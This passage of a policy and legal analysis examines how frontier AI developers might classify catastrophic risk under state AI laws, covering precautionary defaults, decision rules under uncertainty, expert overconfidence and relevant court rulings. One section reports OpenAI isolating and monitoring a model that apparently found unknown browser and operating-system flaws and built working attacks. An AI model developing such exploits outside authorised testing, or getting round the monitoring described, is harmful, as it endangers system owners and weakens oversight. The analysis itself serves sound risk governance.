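Three of the four cautious scores are above their thresholds, and OpenAI decided to treat the model as High as a precaution. The result of the test of unwritten knowledge depended entirely on how OpenAI counted refusals. OpenAI also suspects that this test and the one on unpublished protocols have become too easy to show differences between current models. The evidence was mixed, so the default decided the classification. OpenAI says laboratory studies of how much the model helps people could still change the classification.

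For the Critical level in biology, OpenAI accepted negative test results as enough to lift the default. Astra missed the threshold on all four tests. For example, it scored 0.40 at predicting how mutations affect a human protein, where the threshold was 0.60. OpenAI calls these thresholds preliminary and based three of them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts, so the evidence used to lift a default can depend on judgment as much as the default itself does.

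The clearest success of a precautionary default so far is in cybersecurity. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It isolated the model's test environments, monitored all of the model's work as an agent and paused internal activities that did not yet meet the new security requirements. By September 1, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks, and OpenAI had concluded that it met the Critical threshold. The default had therefore imposed stronger controls for 25 days on a model that turned out to need them. One case doesn't show how often such defaults restrict models that turn out to be below the threshold.

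A company's wording does not reliably show whether a classification is precautionary. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's conclusion in November that its newer models "meet" the High threshold in biology, and notes that their scores on the High-level tests had fallen slightly. OpenAI likewise writes in the summary of the GPT-6 Astra card that the model "reaches" High, and explains only in the detailed section that this is a precaution.

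OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company publishes to comply with California's law, says that OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it was "unable to rule out" that they had, even without direct evidence. OpenAI regards a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, since better tools and techniques may bring out more. The framework adds that a low score on some tests can help rule out a capability, but a high score does not prove that the model has it.

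Under this approach, OpenAI carries the burden of proof and also decides whether it has met that burden. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the process. An outside auditor, such as those Illinois will require from 2028, could at least check whether the evidence OpenAI named in advance exists.

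### From capabilities to casualties

All these decisions concern what a model can do, and none determines whether an incident would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. A model that helps a novice make a known biological agent might contribute to an attack that hurts five people or five thousand. The classification is relevant to a different part of the legal definition, which requires that the model "materially contribute" to the harm.

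OpenAI's framework, for example, doesn't specify how to treat a casualty estimate that falls on both sides of 50, although it restates the legal threshold and says that OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm from three of its four categories of risk. Its one example of caution about uncertain thresholds concerns capabilities. Its summary of the casualty part of the legal definition also mentions deaths but not serious injuries. The summary may not be meant as a complete definition, but a developer that applied it literally would leave out some attacks that the law covers.

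Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks is closer to the legal question than OpenAI's thresholds are. Anterola and colleagues point out that Google DeepMind's threshold depends on "additional expected harm at severe scale," while OpenAI's depend on what the model can do. A model could therefore count as High at OpenAI without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold. To lift a default attached to Google DeepMind's threshold, a developer would need evidence about harm in addition to test scores.

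A developer can use the same structure for casualties: a trigger, a burden of proof, evidence that lifts the default and a review. The evidence is harder to get, because OpenAI could test Astra further but nobody can carry out an attack to count the victims. A default about capability can end within weeks, while one about casualties may last until someone finds a physical limit on the harm or narrows one of the factors behind the estimate, such as the number of people exposed.

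Using both defaults together is also more cautious than using either alone. Suppose the true chance that a model has a dangerous capability is 20%, and the chance that an attack using it would exceed 50 casualties is 10%. The chance that both are true is 2%, but a developer that could defend neither figure would assume both and treat the risk as catastrophic. It should record that it relied on two assumptions, so that it can reopen the decision if it finds evidence against either one.

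### When the probability is known only within a range

Complete ignorance is rare. Analysts often have several plausible distributions and no good reason to trust one over the others. Suppose one model of an attack gives a median of 8 casualties and a spread σ of 0.9, and another gives a median of 35 and a spread of 1.4. The chance of more than 50 casualties is about 2% in the first model and 40% in the second. If the other plausible models fall in between, the developer knows only that the chance is between about 2% and 40%.

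With defensible weights for the models, the developer could average their probabilities. Decision theorists have proposed rules for cases without such weights.

The cautious rule is to act on the worst distribution in the set, the one with the highest exceedance probability. Here that probability is 40%, which the developer compares with its probability cutoff. Decision theorists call this rule maximin because it maximizes the minimum, or worst, result.

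A compromise named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz weights the worst and best members. If α (alpha) is the weight on the worst, from 0 to 1, then

weighted probability = α × highest probability + (1 − α) × lowest probability

For this attack, the weighted probability is 2% + 38% × α. The weight α expresses how cautious the developer wants to be and is not an estimate of which model is right.

Under a unanimity rule, the developer covers the risk only if every plausible distribution puts it above the bar, so the lowest probability decides.

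| Rule | Probability compared with the bar | 5% bar | 50% bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst member (maximin) | 40% | covered | left out |
| Hurwicz, α = 0.5 | 21% | covered | left out |
| Hurwicz, α = 0.05 | 3.9% | left out | left out |
| Unanimity | 2% | left out | left out |

With a 50% bar, the developer leaves the attack out under every rule, because even the most pessimistic model puts the chance of exceeding the threshold below 50%. The choice of rule matters only if the bar is between 2% and 40%. With a 5% bar, the Hurwicz rule covers the attack when α is more than about 0.08, so a developer could leave it out only by giving the optimistic model at least about 92% of the weight.

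Comparing the highest probability with the bar is a shortcut. In full, maximin compares the worst expected cost of each decision, using F (false inclusion) and M (missed risk) from the cost-of-error formula:

1. Covering the attack has its highest expected cost when p is 2%, which gives 0.98F.
2. Leaving the attack out has its highest expected cost when p is 40%, which gives 0.40M.
3. Covering the attack has the lower worst cost when 0.40M is greater than 0.98F, or when M is more than 2.45 times F.

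A 5% bar corresponds to M = 19F and a 50% bar to M = F, so the full calculation gives the same answers as the table. The shortcut and the full calculation can differ at other bars. If a missed risk is twice as bad as a false inclusion, the bar is 33%, and the shortcut covers the attack because 40% is above the bar. The full calculation leaves it out because it also includes the case where the developer pays to cover a minor risk. A framework that adopts "maximin" should specify which version it uses.

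"Unanimity" can also mean two things. The developer could cover the attack only if every model puts its probability at or above the bar, in which case one low estimate is enough to exclude it. Or the developer could exclude the attack only if every model puts its probability below the bar, which is the same as comparing the highest estimate with the bar. The second rule places the burden of proof where a precautionary default does. With a 5% bar, the developer could lift the default by showing that every plausible model gives a probability below 5%.

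These rules give great influence to whoever decides which models are plausible. Suppose nine analysts estimate 2% and a tenth estimates 40%. The average is 5.8%, but the worst-member rule uses 40% and would do so even if 99 analysts had estimated 2%. If the developer admits every conceivable model, the range runs from 0% to 100%, so the worst-member rule covers every risk and the unanimity rule covers none.

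### Objections and limits on the default

Critics of precaution object that almost any scenario could conceivably exceed the threshold. A phishing email might lead to a stolen password, which might let an attacker shut down a hospital's computers during an emergency, and more than 50 patients might die. If conceivable harm were enough, a developer would have to treat ordinary phishing as a catastrophic risk.

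A plausibility test can limit the precautionary default. Before the default applies, someone would have to write down the path from the model's help to more than 50 casualties and support each step with a precedent, an experiment or the reasoned judgment of a specialist. The test also has to cover the path as a whole. If each of five steps has a one in ten chance given the earlier ones, every step may look plausible, but the chance of completing all five is one in 100,000. Specialists who can't agree on a path's exact probability may still agree that it is below a low ceiling, such as one in 1,000, and the developer could then exclude the path.

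The same test can determine which models enter the set. Both pessimistic and optimistic models would need evidence for their assumptions. Otherwise a developer could defeat a unanimity rule by commissioning one reassuring estimate.

Another objection is that precaution creates risks of its own. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle gives no guidance, because every option carries risks and the principle therefore forbids them all. For example, OpenAI warned in *Path to Astra* that the extra checks in its cyber safeguards could slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity. If those checks keep a hospital's security team from using the model to find a flaw, an attacker may find it first.

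This objection is strong against a default that bans an activity, but weaker against one that requires a developer to assess a risk and choose its own mitigations. Sunstein also accepts a limited form of precaution against catastrophes, provided regulators consider its drawbacks. The developer can limit those drawbacks by fitting the safeguards to the danger. Anthropic designed its ASL-3 filters to block a narrow class of weapons-related help and not single, commonly available facts, though it acknowledged that the filters might still block some legitimate questions. OpenAI planned to open Astra's advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers first and then to more defenders. A framework could require the developer to record the harm a safeguard might cause next to the harm it might prevent.

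A default that covers too many risks also leaves less time to assess each one. Suppose a developer's safety team has 2,000 hours a year for assessments and a thorough assessment takes 200 hours, so the team can assess ten risks properly. If the default adds 50 more and the team divides its time evenly, each risk gets about 33 hours, which may be too little for the most serious ones.

Starting with lighter duties reduces this problem. The team could spend ten hours on an initial look at each of the 60 risks, which would take 600 hours and leave time for seven thorough assessments, still three fewer than the original ten. OpenAI already uses "lighter-touch" evaluations when it updates a model or suspects that a model's risks have changed. Since the law holds a developer to its own framework, the developer should write the lighter duties into that framework beforehand, along with the findings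 that would lead to a full assessment.

A time limit can keep precautionary classifications from accumulating. Astra's precautionary classification for cyber risk lasted 25 days, while OpenAI was still relying on one for biology more than a year after releasing ChatGPT agent. OpenAI's framework calls for deciding every six months whether to update the safety reports for its most capable models, and for reviewing the framework itself at least once a year, but neither provision makes a precautionary classification expire.

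If the precautionary default simply lapsed at its deadline, a developer could escape it by doing no research and waiting. A better rule would require the developer to apply an ordinary decision rule to a new estimate, show that the evidence now rules the risk out, or renew the default and publish an account of what it tried to find out.

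## When the interval itself is disputed or too narrow

The decision rules for scenarios A to D assume that the analyst's interval is accurate. But people's 90% intervals are usually too narrow, and two qualified experts can give intervals that barely overlap. Either problem can change whether a developer covers a risk.

### How each rule responds to a wider interval

Suppose the range of 4 to 100 casualties in scenario A, which the analyst called a 90% interval, really has only a 50% chance of containing the result. The median is still 20, but the spread must be larger. In a bell curve, half of the probability lies within 0.674 standard deviations of the center, so

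σ = ln(100 ÷ 20) ÷ 0.674 = 2.39

instead of 0.98. The true 90% interval then runs from 0.4 to about 1,010 casualties.

| Rule | Interval as stated | If it is really a 50% interval | Decision on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median above 50 | 20 | 20 | left out both times |
| Exceedance probability above 25% | 17% | 35% | changes to covered |
| Mean above 50 | 32 | about 345 | changes to covered |
| 95th percentile above 50 | 100 | about 1,010 | covered both times |

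The median rule ignores the width of the interval, so overconfidence about the width doesn't affect it. The upper-bound rule already covered A, but it can miss smaller attacks. With A's original spread, the rule's cutoff is a median of 10 casualties, and with the wider spread it falls to about 1. A developer that trusted the stated intervals would leave out every attack with a median between about 1 and 10 that the rule would cover if applied to the true spread.

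The mean changes the most. In scenario B, the same correction raises it from 105 to more than 380,000 casualties, mostly because of the lognormal's long tail. A developer using the mean rule would therefore have to cap the number of casualties.

### How often experts' intervals contain the truth

Psychologists test intervals by asking about quantities whose true values they can look up. *Overconfidence in interval estimates* (McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv, 2008) reports that 90% intervals typically contain the true value only 30% to 60% of the time. In the paper's own experiment, 43 information technology professionals and 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, gave 90% intervals for 40 quantities. Twenty were about the industry and 20 about the university, so each group was the expert on half. The instructions told participants to expect about four of their intervals to miss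 the true value.

On questions whose answer was a percentage, the experts' intervals contained the truth 44% of the time and the novices' 41%, not a reliable difference. On questions about other quantities, the figures were 43% and 36%. The experts knew more, and their intervals were centered closer to the truth, but on the percentage questions they gave narrower intervals, which canceled most of the advantage. McKenzie and colleagues asked 136 other students to predict these results. The students expected the experts' intervals to contain the truth about 75% of the time, and a regulator reading an expert's interval could easily overestimate its reliability in the same way.

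A narrow interval can be useful even when it misses the true value. McKenzie and colleagues give the example of a house that sells for $525,000. Many people would probably prefer an estimate of $480,000 to $520,000, which just misses, over one of $200,000 to $800,000. But a developer using the upper-bound rule needs the top of the interval to be right, because its decision depends on that figure.

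The participants in that experiment did not estimate such quantities for a living, but evidence from the pandemic suggests that the results also apply to professional forecasts. In *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, 93 experts gave 75% intervals for four outcomes. Their intervals contained an average of 1.82 of the four outcomes, whereas well-calibrated intervals would have contained three on average. The intervals from 1,459 nonexperts contained an average of 0.49. All four questions concerned the same pandemic, however, so one misjudgment could have caused several misses.

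The broadest evidence comes from formal studies in fields such as nuclear safety, volcanic hazards and food-borne disease. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) reviewed 49 of these studies, in which 530 experts answered a total of 580 test questions from their own fields. About three-quarters of the experts failed a calibration test that only about 5% of well-calibrated experts would fail. *Are experts overconfident?*, an interdisciplinary review, likewise found that experts' intervals were too narrow however researchers defined expertise.

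Better questioning makes experts' intervals more reliable. *How To Survey Confidence* quotes a study in which experts were asked for a realistic lower limit, an upper limit and a best guess, and then for their confidence in the range. Their 80% intervals contained the true value 68% of the time. Asking for more certainty may not help, because, as an essay co-written by Matthew Mandelkern points out, people give intervals of similar width whether they are asked for 50%, 90% or 99% confidence. The percentage attached to an interval may therefore be a poor guide to how cautious the expert was.

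### Correcting an interval that is too narrow

If experts are overconfident by a predictable amount, an analyst can widen their intervals. In *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges*, Gelman (2025) starts from a classic experiment in which 50% intervals contained only a third of the true values. He suggests writing down a reasonable range without worrying about its exact probability, then making it 1.5 times as wide. For quantities that are always positive, such as casualties, he widens the range on a logarithmic scale.

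In scenario A, this changes the 90% interval from 4–100 to about 2–224. The exceedance probability rises to 27% and the mean to 59, so the developer would cover A under either a 25% bar or the mean rule. A factor of about 1.4 would be enough to change the result under both rules. The success rate of 68% for 80% intervals implies a factor of about 1.3, which would leave A just short of both, with an exceedance probability of 23% and a mean of 44. The decision on A can therefore depend on how the analyst questioned the experts.

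Larger corrections are also plausible. *Overconfidence in interval estimates* (Soll and Klayman, 2004) found that some intervals were only 40% as large as they needed to be, which implies widening them by a factor of 2.5. That is close to the factor of 2.4 that turns A's stated interval into a 50% interval.

Experts who know about overconfidence may have already widened their intervals, in which case an analyst who widens them again will overstate the uncertainty. Gelman tried widening his own estimate of how many yards the football player Tom Brady passed for in his career. His first range, 20,000 to 100,000, already contained the answer of 89,214, so widening it only made it less informative. Gelman's post also quotes a reply from Jon Baron, who doubts that any mathematical fix will work consistently.

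No single factor suits everyone, either. Lin and Bier (2008, *A study of expert overconfidence*) analyzed about 5,000 expert 90% intervals with known answers and found that overconfidence differed significantly among studies, experts and questions. A developer could instead give its own experts test questions, such as the casualties in past chemical accidents, and calculate the factor from their results. It should choose the factor before seeing how it affects any decision, and publish the original intervals alongside the corrected ones.

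### When experts disagree

Suppose one expert's 90% interval for an attack is 2 to 50 casualties and another's is 40 to 1,000. If both distributions are lognormal, the medians are 10 and 200, and both have the same spread as scenario A. The probability of exceeding the threshold is 5% under the first expert's estimate and 92% under the second's.

The developer could average the two probabilities, which treats the experts as equally likely to be right and gives 49%. It could instead average the logarithms of their estimates at each percentile, which produces a single lognormal with a median of 45 and a 45% probability of exceeding the threshold. Or it could use the more worried expert's estimate, as the worst-member rule for sets of plausible distributions would require.

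| Method | Median | Exceedance probability | Mean | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less worried expert only | 10 | 5% | 16 | 50 |
| Average of logarithms | 45 | 45% | 72 | 224 |
| Average of probabilities | 45 | 49% | about 170 | about 700 |
| More worried expert only | 200 | 92% | 323 | 1,000 |

With either average, the developer covers the attack under a 25% bar, the mean rule or the upper-bound rule, but not under the median rule. If the developer follows the more worried expert, it covers the attack under all four rules. If it follows the less worried expert, it leaves the attack out under all four, because that expert's 95th percentile is exactly 50 and the threshold is more than 50.

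The two averages nearly agree here because the threshold is close to the middle of the combined estimate, but they can differ much more when the threshold is in the tail. If we divide all the experts' figures by five, their intervals become 0.4 to 10 and 8 to 200. Averaging the probabilities then gives 21%, while averaging the logarithms gives 3.9%. A developer with a 5% bar would cover the attack only if it averaged the probabilities.

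Averaging the logarithms ignores the disagreement between the experts. In the original example, the combined 90% interval runs from 9 to 224, and the ratio between its endpoints is no larger than in either expert's own interval. Cooke and colleagues make the same point with two experts whose 90% intervals are 0 to 1 and 10 to 11. Averaging the endpoints gives 5 to 6, a range that neither expert considers likely. They call this way of combining distributions a "rather severe mistake," and recommend averaging the probabilities if the analyst has no information about which experts are better.

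In their data, combining full distributions also worked better for producing a single best estimate. Errors from averaging the experts' medians were typically 1.46 times as large as errors from taking the median of the combined distribution. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The average of their medians was 533, while the median of the combined distribution was close to the true number, 200.

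Cooke and colleagues prefer to give more weight to experts who do well on test questions. On questions not used to set the weights, the weighted combinations scored better than equally weighted ones in 42 of the 49 studies. However, the gain came from narrower distributions, and calibration was slightly worse. The benefit is therefore mixed for a safety decision, because an interval that is too narrow can leave out a catastrophic outcome.

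Varying the experts' weights can also show how much their disagreement matters. In the example with intervals of 2 to 50 and 40 to 1,000, a developer with a 25% bar could leave the attack out only if the expert with the higher estimates had less than about 23% of the weight. Under the median rule, raising that expert's weight from 50% to 52% would be enough to include it.

### How recent AI risk studies handle uncertainty

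*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) breaks an AI-assisted attack into parts, such as the number of attackers, each step's chance of success and the damage. For each part, experts give the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess and their confidence that the range contains the true value. They answer alone, discuss the results and then answer again, without having to agree.

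The analysts fit a distribution to each answer and combine the parts by Monte Carlo simulation. In each run, the computer picks one expert at random and uses only that expert's distributions. This is equivalent to averaging the experts' probabilities, so disagreement among them widens the final range. Using one expert's answers throughout a run also means that if an expert is pessimistic about every step, the simulation includes attacks in which every step goes well for the attacker.

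Review by one expert can catch a misplaced best guess and still produce an interval that is too narrow. To test whether a reviewer would notice bad estimates, Murray and colleagues gave a cybersecurity expert 12 probabilities, three of which they had altered, and warned that some might be false. The expert disagreed with all three altered ones. For one step, they had raised the best guess from 50% to 85%, and the expert suggested 60%. However, the expert's range of 40% to 80% was narrower than their original range of 20% to 90%.

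Because few people are experts in both AI and the relevant field, the method can also use language models to make estimates. The instructions include a warning that the model has been overconfident in the past. This may encourage wider ranges, but it does not replace measuring how often those ranges contain the true value.

For the AI laws, the method has a more serious limitation, which Murray and colleagues acknowledge. Their intervals describe uncertainty about the average result, not how much individual attacks vary, so they probably underestimate risks with a long tail. Suppose experts were certain that a type of attack hurt 20 people on average. If casualties followed a lognormal distribution with σ equal to 1, about 8% of attacks would still hurt more than 50. A developer that treated the interval for the average as a severity distribution would put that chance at zero. Murray and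 colleagues recommend modeling tail risks separately.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes having one group write a detailed catastrophe scenario and insurance underwriters then estimate its probability and losses. The proposal is modeled on an American terrorism insurance program that asks insurers to estimate their losses from invented attacks, such as a car bomb that spreads radioactive cesium over Atlanta. Because the underwriters did not write the scenario, they can give it a low probability even if it is frightening. But the proposal is theoretical, and it helps only if the underwriters are better judges than the writers.

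In their mathematical model, errors in the loss estimates average out to zero, so they increase the variance but leave the expected loss unchanged. By contrast, correcting the interval in scenario A raised the mean more than tenfold, because it kept the median fixed and stretched the upper tail. A developer using the mean rule therefore needs to know whether its experts' errors cancel out or systematically understate the tail.

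Carpenter and colleagues also consider how one expert's exaggerated estimate can push the total expected harm over a "red line" at which a regulator would ban or delay a technology. This is more likely early in the process, when the average includes few other scenarios. They warn against imposing the strictest response just because an exercise produced a horrific result. Always following the most worried expert is similarly vulnerable to exaggeration.

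### The value of further study

A developer with a doubtful interval can also pay for more research before making a final decision. Carpenter and colleagues recommend another round of study when its expected benefits exceed its cost. For scenario A, the cost-of-error formula gives an upper limit on those benefits, where F is again the cost of a false inclusion and M is the cost of a missed risk.

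| | M = 19F | M = F |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of covering A | 0.83F | 0.83F |
| Expected cost of leaving A out | 3.23F | 0.17F |
| Better choice without a study | cover | leave out |
| Most that a study could save | 0.83F | 0.17F |

Perfect information would remove the chance of a mistake, so it is worth the expected cost of the best choice a developer could make without it. If a false inclusion costs $2 million, a developer that considers a missed risk 19 times as bad should pay at most about $1.7 million for a study of A. One that considers the errors equally bad should pay at most about $350,000. If A's interval is really a 50% interval, the exceedance probability is 35%, so the limit falls to $1.3 million for the first developer and rises to $700,000 for the second.

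Real studies are worth less than this, because no study can remove the variation between possible attacks. Suppose research on a toxic agent has an 80% chance of showing that it is weak, which would lower the exceedance probability to 2%, and a 20% chance of showing that it is strong, which would raise it to 77%. With M = 19F, the developer would cover the risk only if the study showed that the agent is strong. The study would reduce the expected cost from 0.83F to 0.35F, so it is worth 0.48F, or about $960,000.

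A study can't help with this decision if none of its possible results would change the decision. If the possible results were exceedance probabilities of 8% and 44%, a developer with a 5% cutoff would cover A either way. The study might still help the developer choose better safeguards. Murray and colleagues suggest using the risk model to find which uncertain quantity, or which disagreement between experts, most affects the result. A developer can then study that first.

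### What applies during the study

While it waits for results, the developer still has to treat the risk as covered or not, and it should generally make the choice it would have made if no study were possible. Suppose the study takes six months of a two-year plan, and the costs of both errors build up evenly over time. If M = 19F, the developer should cover A for those six months, because covering it has an expected cost of 0.21F, compared with 0.81F for leaving it out. If M = F, leaving it out has the lower expected cost, at 0.04F.

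That principle needs an exception for steps that cannot be undone. A developer can add a risk to its framework later, but it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. If the study could show that releasing the model for download is too dangerous, the developer should wait for the result, even if its current estimate is below the legal threshold.

If the developer hasn't chosen how to combine its experts' estimates or correct their intervals, it should cover the risk if any of the methods it is considering would lead it to do so. Otherwise it could keep a risk out of its framework by leaving the disagreement unresolved. As with a precautionary default, it should also set a deadline and state beforehand which results would change the decision.

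## What the laws' wording and past court rulings imply for doubtful cases

A developer that picks a decision rule is interpreting a statute, and a court could disagree. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have interpreted the definition of catastrophic risk. California's act has been in force only since January, and the other two have not yet taken effect. Courts may also hear few cases. In Illinois only the attorney general can sue over violations, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the three acts. For now, the best evidence of how a court would rule is the wording of the acts and how courts have handled similar questions under other laws.

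### The wording of the California act

The California definition requires a "foreseeable and material risk." In *Bigbee v. Pacific Telephone* (1983), a negligence case about a man hit by a car in a telephone booth, the California Supreme Court said that foreseeability includes anything likely enough that a reasonably thoughtful person would take it into account, and is not measured by "what is more probable than not." In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a securities case, the US Supreme Court held that whether an uncertain event is material to investors depends on both its probability and its size. Neither case binds a court interpreting the AI act, but both count against a rule that ignores any harm that is less likely than not.

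The definition's sentence structure is a stronger argument for a low bar. The risk it describes is that the developer's work will contribute to more than 50 casualties, so it includes the chance that the attack happens at all. If each of the four scenarios had a 10% chance of happening while the plan is in force, the chance of more than 50 casualties would be 1.7% for A, 3.1% for B, 7.1% for C and 0.3% for D. A court that required this chance to be above 50% would exclude all four, along with nearly every other risk the legislature had in mind.

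The duty to assess is worded even more loosely. In AGORA's copy of the act, the framework must describe how the developer identifies capabilities that "could pose a catastrophic risk," and how it uses outsiders to assess "the potential for catastrophic risks." A developer therefore has to examine a model before it knows whether any risk meets the definition, even if it expects that none will.

The phrase "will materially contribute" best supports a higher bar. The legislature wrote "could" in the framework duty, "may" in a finding about smaller developers and "will" in the definition, and courts usually presume such differences are deliberate. The definition also requires both the risk and the contribution to be material, which suggests lawmakers wanted to exclude slight dangers.

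However, "will" describes the outcome, not its likelihood, so the phrase matters more for causation. If a model adds almost nothing to an attack that would have happened anyway, the risk is outside the definition no matter how many people the attack might hurt.

The exceedance and upper-bound decision rules fit the text best, because the definition describes an event and the risk of an event is naturally a probability. The median rule is hard to reconcile with the ordinary sense of "risk".

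The mean rule only partly fits the text. It can leave out an attack that would probably cross the threshold, such as one with a 60% chance of hurting 60 people. But the legislature declared that safety will depend partly on developers taking care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks." Courts can use such declarations to resolve an ambiguity, and this one supports giving extra weight to very large harms. A developer could therefore use the mean to add risks like D to its framework, but the text gives little support for using it to remove risks.

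A precautionary default suits the words "could pose" and "potential" but fits "foreseeable" less well, because a harm that nobody can trace to the model is hard to call foreseeable. This difficulty largely disappears if the default applies only once there is a written, plausible path from the model to the harm.

### How much the developer may decide

California's act requires a large developer to describe in its framework how it "approaches" each topic, but leaves the content to the developer. The developer may define its own capability thresholds, but the courts decide what the legal term "catastrophic risk" means. If a developer covered only attacks with more than a 50% chance of exceeding the legal threshold, the attorney general could argue that its framework fails to address risks the act covers. That argument would be much weaker against a developer that used a 10% cutoff and explained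 why.

A developer must also publish any material modification of its framework within 30 days, with a justification. Raising the bar from 5% to 25% just before releasing a model would probably count as material, because it would remove risks like A from the framework. The act lets a developer redact trade secrets and information that would endanger security, but a bar of 5% or 25% is unlikely to be either.

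The good-faith exception protects only statements about catastrophic risk and about compliance, and only if they were both honest and reasonable under the circumstances. It does not excuse a developer that failed to write, publish or follow a framework.

Suppose a developer's only serious risk is scenario B, with a median of 20 casualties and a 31% chance of more than 50. If the developer announces that its model poses no catastrophic risk, it may honestly believe this because it used the median, but a court could find the statement unreasonable. The developer would be safer saying that it treats a risk as catastrophic when the median is above 50, and publishing both of B's figures so that readers can judge the rule for themselves. This disclosure protects the statement, but a court could still find the rule too lax.

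### Court rulings on uncertain dangers

In the 1970s the US Environmental Protection Agency ordered refiners to reduce the lead in gasoline. The Clean Air Act let it regulate fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger" public health, and the manufacturers argued that this required proof of actual harm. In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the order by five votes to four. Judge J. Skelly Wright wrote that danger combines "reciprocal elements of risk and harm, or probability and severity," and has no fixed probability. Even a small chance of harm can therefore be a danger if the harm is great, and a lesser harm can be one if it is likely enough.

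*Ethyl* corresponds to a probability bar that falls as the harm grows, which is close to the mean rule. If the bar were 25% for an attack that would hurt 100 people and fell in proportion, it would be 0.25% for one that would hurt 10,000. D, with its 3% chance of success, would easily pass that bar but fail a fixed 25% one. The court did set a limit, citing an earlier case in which regulators needed to give a reactor disaster only minimal attention because it was so improbable.

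The ruling also weakens the argument from the word "will," since the court read "will endanger" as a precautionary standard. Congress changed the phrase in 1977 to "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger," which supported the court's approach. A developer could reply that California's legislature had this clearer wording available and did not use it. The analogy is also limited because the judges were reviewing an expert agency's decision about a pollutant that most people were breathing, whereas under the AI acts a company makes the first judgment about an attack that may never happen.

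Four years later, the Supreme Court was less accommodating in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), known as the *Benzene* case. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1, relying on a precautionary default that no level of a cancer-causing chemical is safe unless shown otherwise. The Court struck down the new limit. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for four justices, said that the agency first had to find a "significant risk" at the existing level.

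Stevens said, for example, that a one in a billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one in a thousand chance of death from inhaling gasoline vapor significant. If the AI acts' definition required a one in a thousand risk, A would meet it if the attack had a 0.6% chance of happening, and D would meet it at 3.3%. But Stevens was discussing the danger to one person, so his figure can't be applied directly to an incident that hurts more than 50.

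*Benzene* also distinguishes the probability that makes a risk significant from how sure the agency must be that the risk is that large, which the opinion set at more likely than not. Suppose a risk is significant if it has more than a 10% chance of exceeding the casualty or loss threshold, and three equally credible models put that chance at 1%, 2% and 30%. Their average of 11% is above 10%, but only one of the three models puts the chance that high, so an agency that had to show that the chance was more likely than not above 10% would fail.

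The agency might still succeed by relying on the 30% model, if the model has enough scientific support. Stevens allowed the agency to make protective assumptions as long as they were "supported by a body of reputable scientific thought." In practice, this permission could matter more than the standard of proof.

*Benzene* therefore supports an exceedance rule with a low bar, and weighs against letting an agency substitute a default for a finding. It doesn't prevent a developer from adopting a default for its own framework, because that imposes no duty on anyone else. The opinion's authority is also limited, because it interpreted a particular workplace law and the fifth justice who voted to strike down the benzene limit did so for a different reason.

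### Court rulings on uncertain amounts of money

Federal courts regularly decide whether an uncertain amount exceeds a legal threshold. They can hear many disputes between citizens of different states only if more than a set amount, currently $75,000, is at stake, and they have to decide this before anyone knows what a jury would award.

In *St. Paul Mercury Indemnity Co. v. Red Cab Co.* (1938), a taxi company sued for $4,000 when a case like its own had to involve more than $3,000 to be heard in federal court. It later itemized losses of less than $1,400, but the Supreme Court held that the federal court could keep the case. A figure claimed in good faith controls unless it appears "to a legal certainty" that the claim is really for less than the threshold. Applied to casualties, this rule would cover a risk unless evidence ruled out more than 50 casualties, as a precautionary default does,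 so it would cover all four scenarios.

In *Dart Cherokee Basin Operating Co. v. Owens* (2014), a company wanted to move a class action over gas royalties to federal court, where the threshold was $5 million. It put the amount at stake at more than $8 million. The Supreme Court held that a plausible statement of the amount is enough at first. If the other side disputes it, both sides submit evidence and the judge decides whether the amount is more likely than not above the threshold (the "preponderance of the evidence" standard). Applied to a severity estimate, this standard is the median rule, and only C would be covered.

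The preponderance test matches the median rule only loosely, because the amount at stake is different from the amount a plaintiff will probably win. A plaintiff with a 10% chance of winning $1 million still has $1 million at stake. The federal appeals court in Chicago explained in *Meridian Security Insurance Co. v. Sadowski* (2006) that preponderance applies to disputed facts, such as how badly someone was hurt. Once those facts are settled, the case stays in federal court unless it is legally certain that they could not support a large enough award. So even under the preponderance test, judges look toward the upper end of the possible awards.

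| Ruling | Test | Closest decision rule | Scenarios covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ethyl* | probability and severity together | mean rule, or a bar that falls as harm grows | B, C, D under the mean rule |
| *Benzene* | significant risk, shown to be more likely than not | exceedance rule with a low bar | A, B, C at 5%; all four at 1% |
| *St. Paul Mercury* | above the line unless legally certain to be below it | precautionary default | all four |
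| *Dart Cherokee* | more likely than not to be above the line | median rule | C |

The two cases about money are weak guides to how strict the standard should be. If a judge misjudges the amount, the dispute usually goes to a different court and nobody is injured, so overestimating is about as bad as underestimating. *Ethyl* and *Benzene* are closer to the AI acts because they concern threats to life. *Dart Cherokee* is more useful as a model of procedure. Under a similar procedure, a regulator could accept a developer's classification if it was plausible and ask for evidence only when there was reason to doubt it.

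### Reporting an incident while the losses are uncertain

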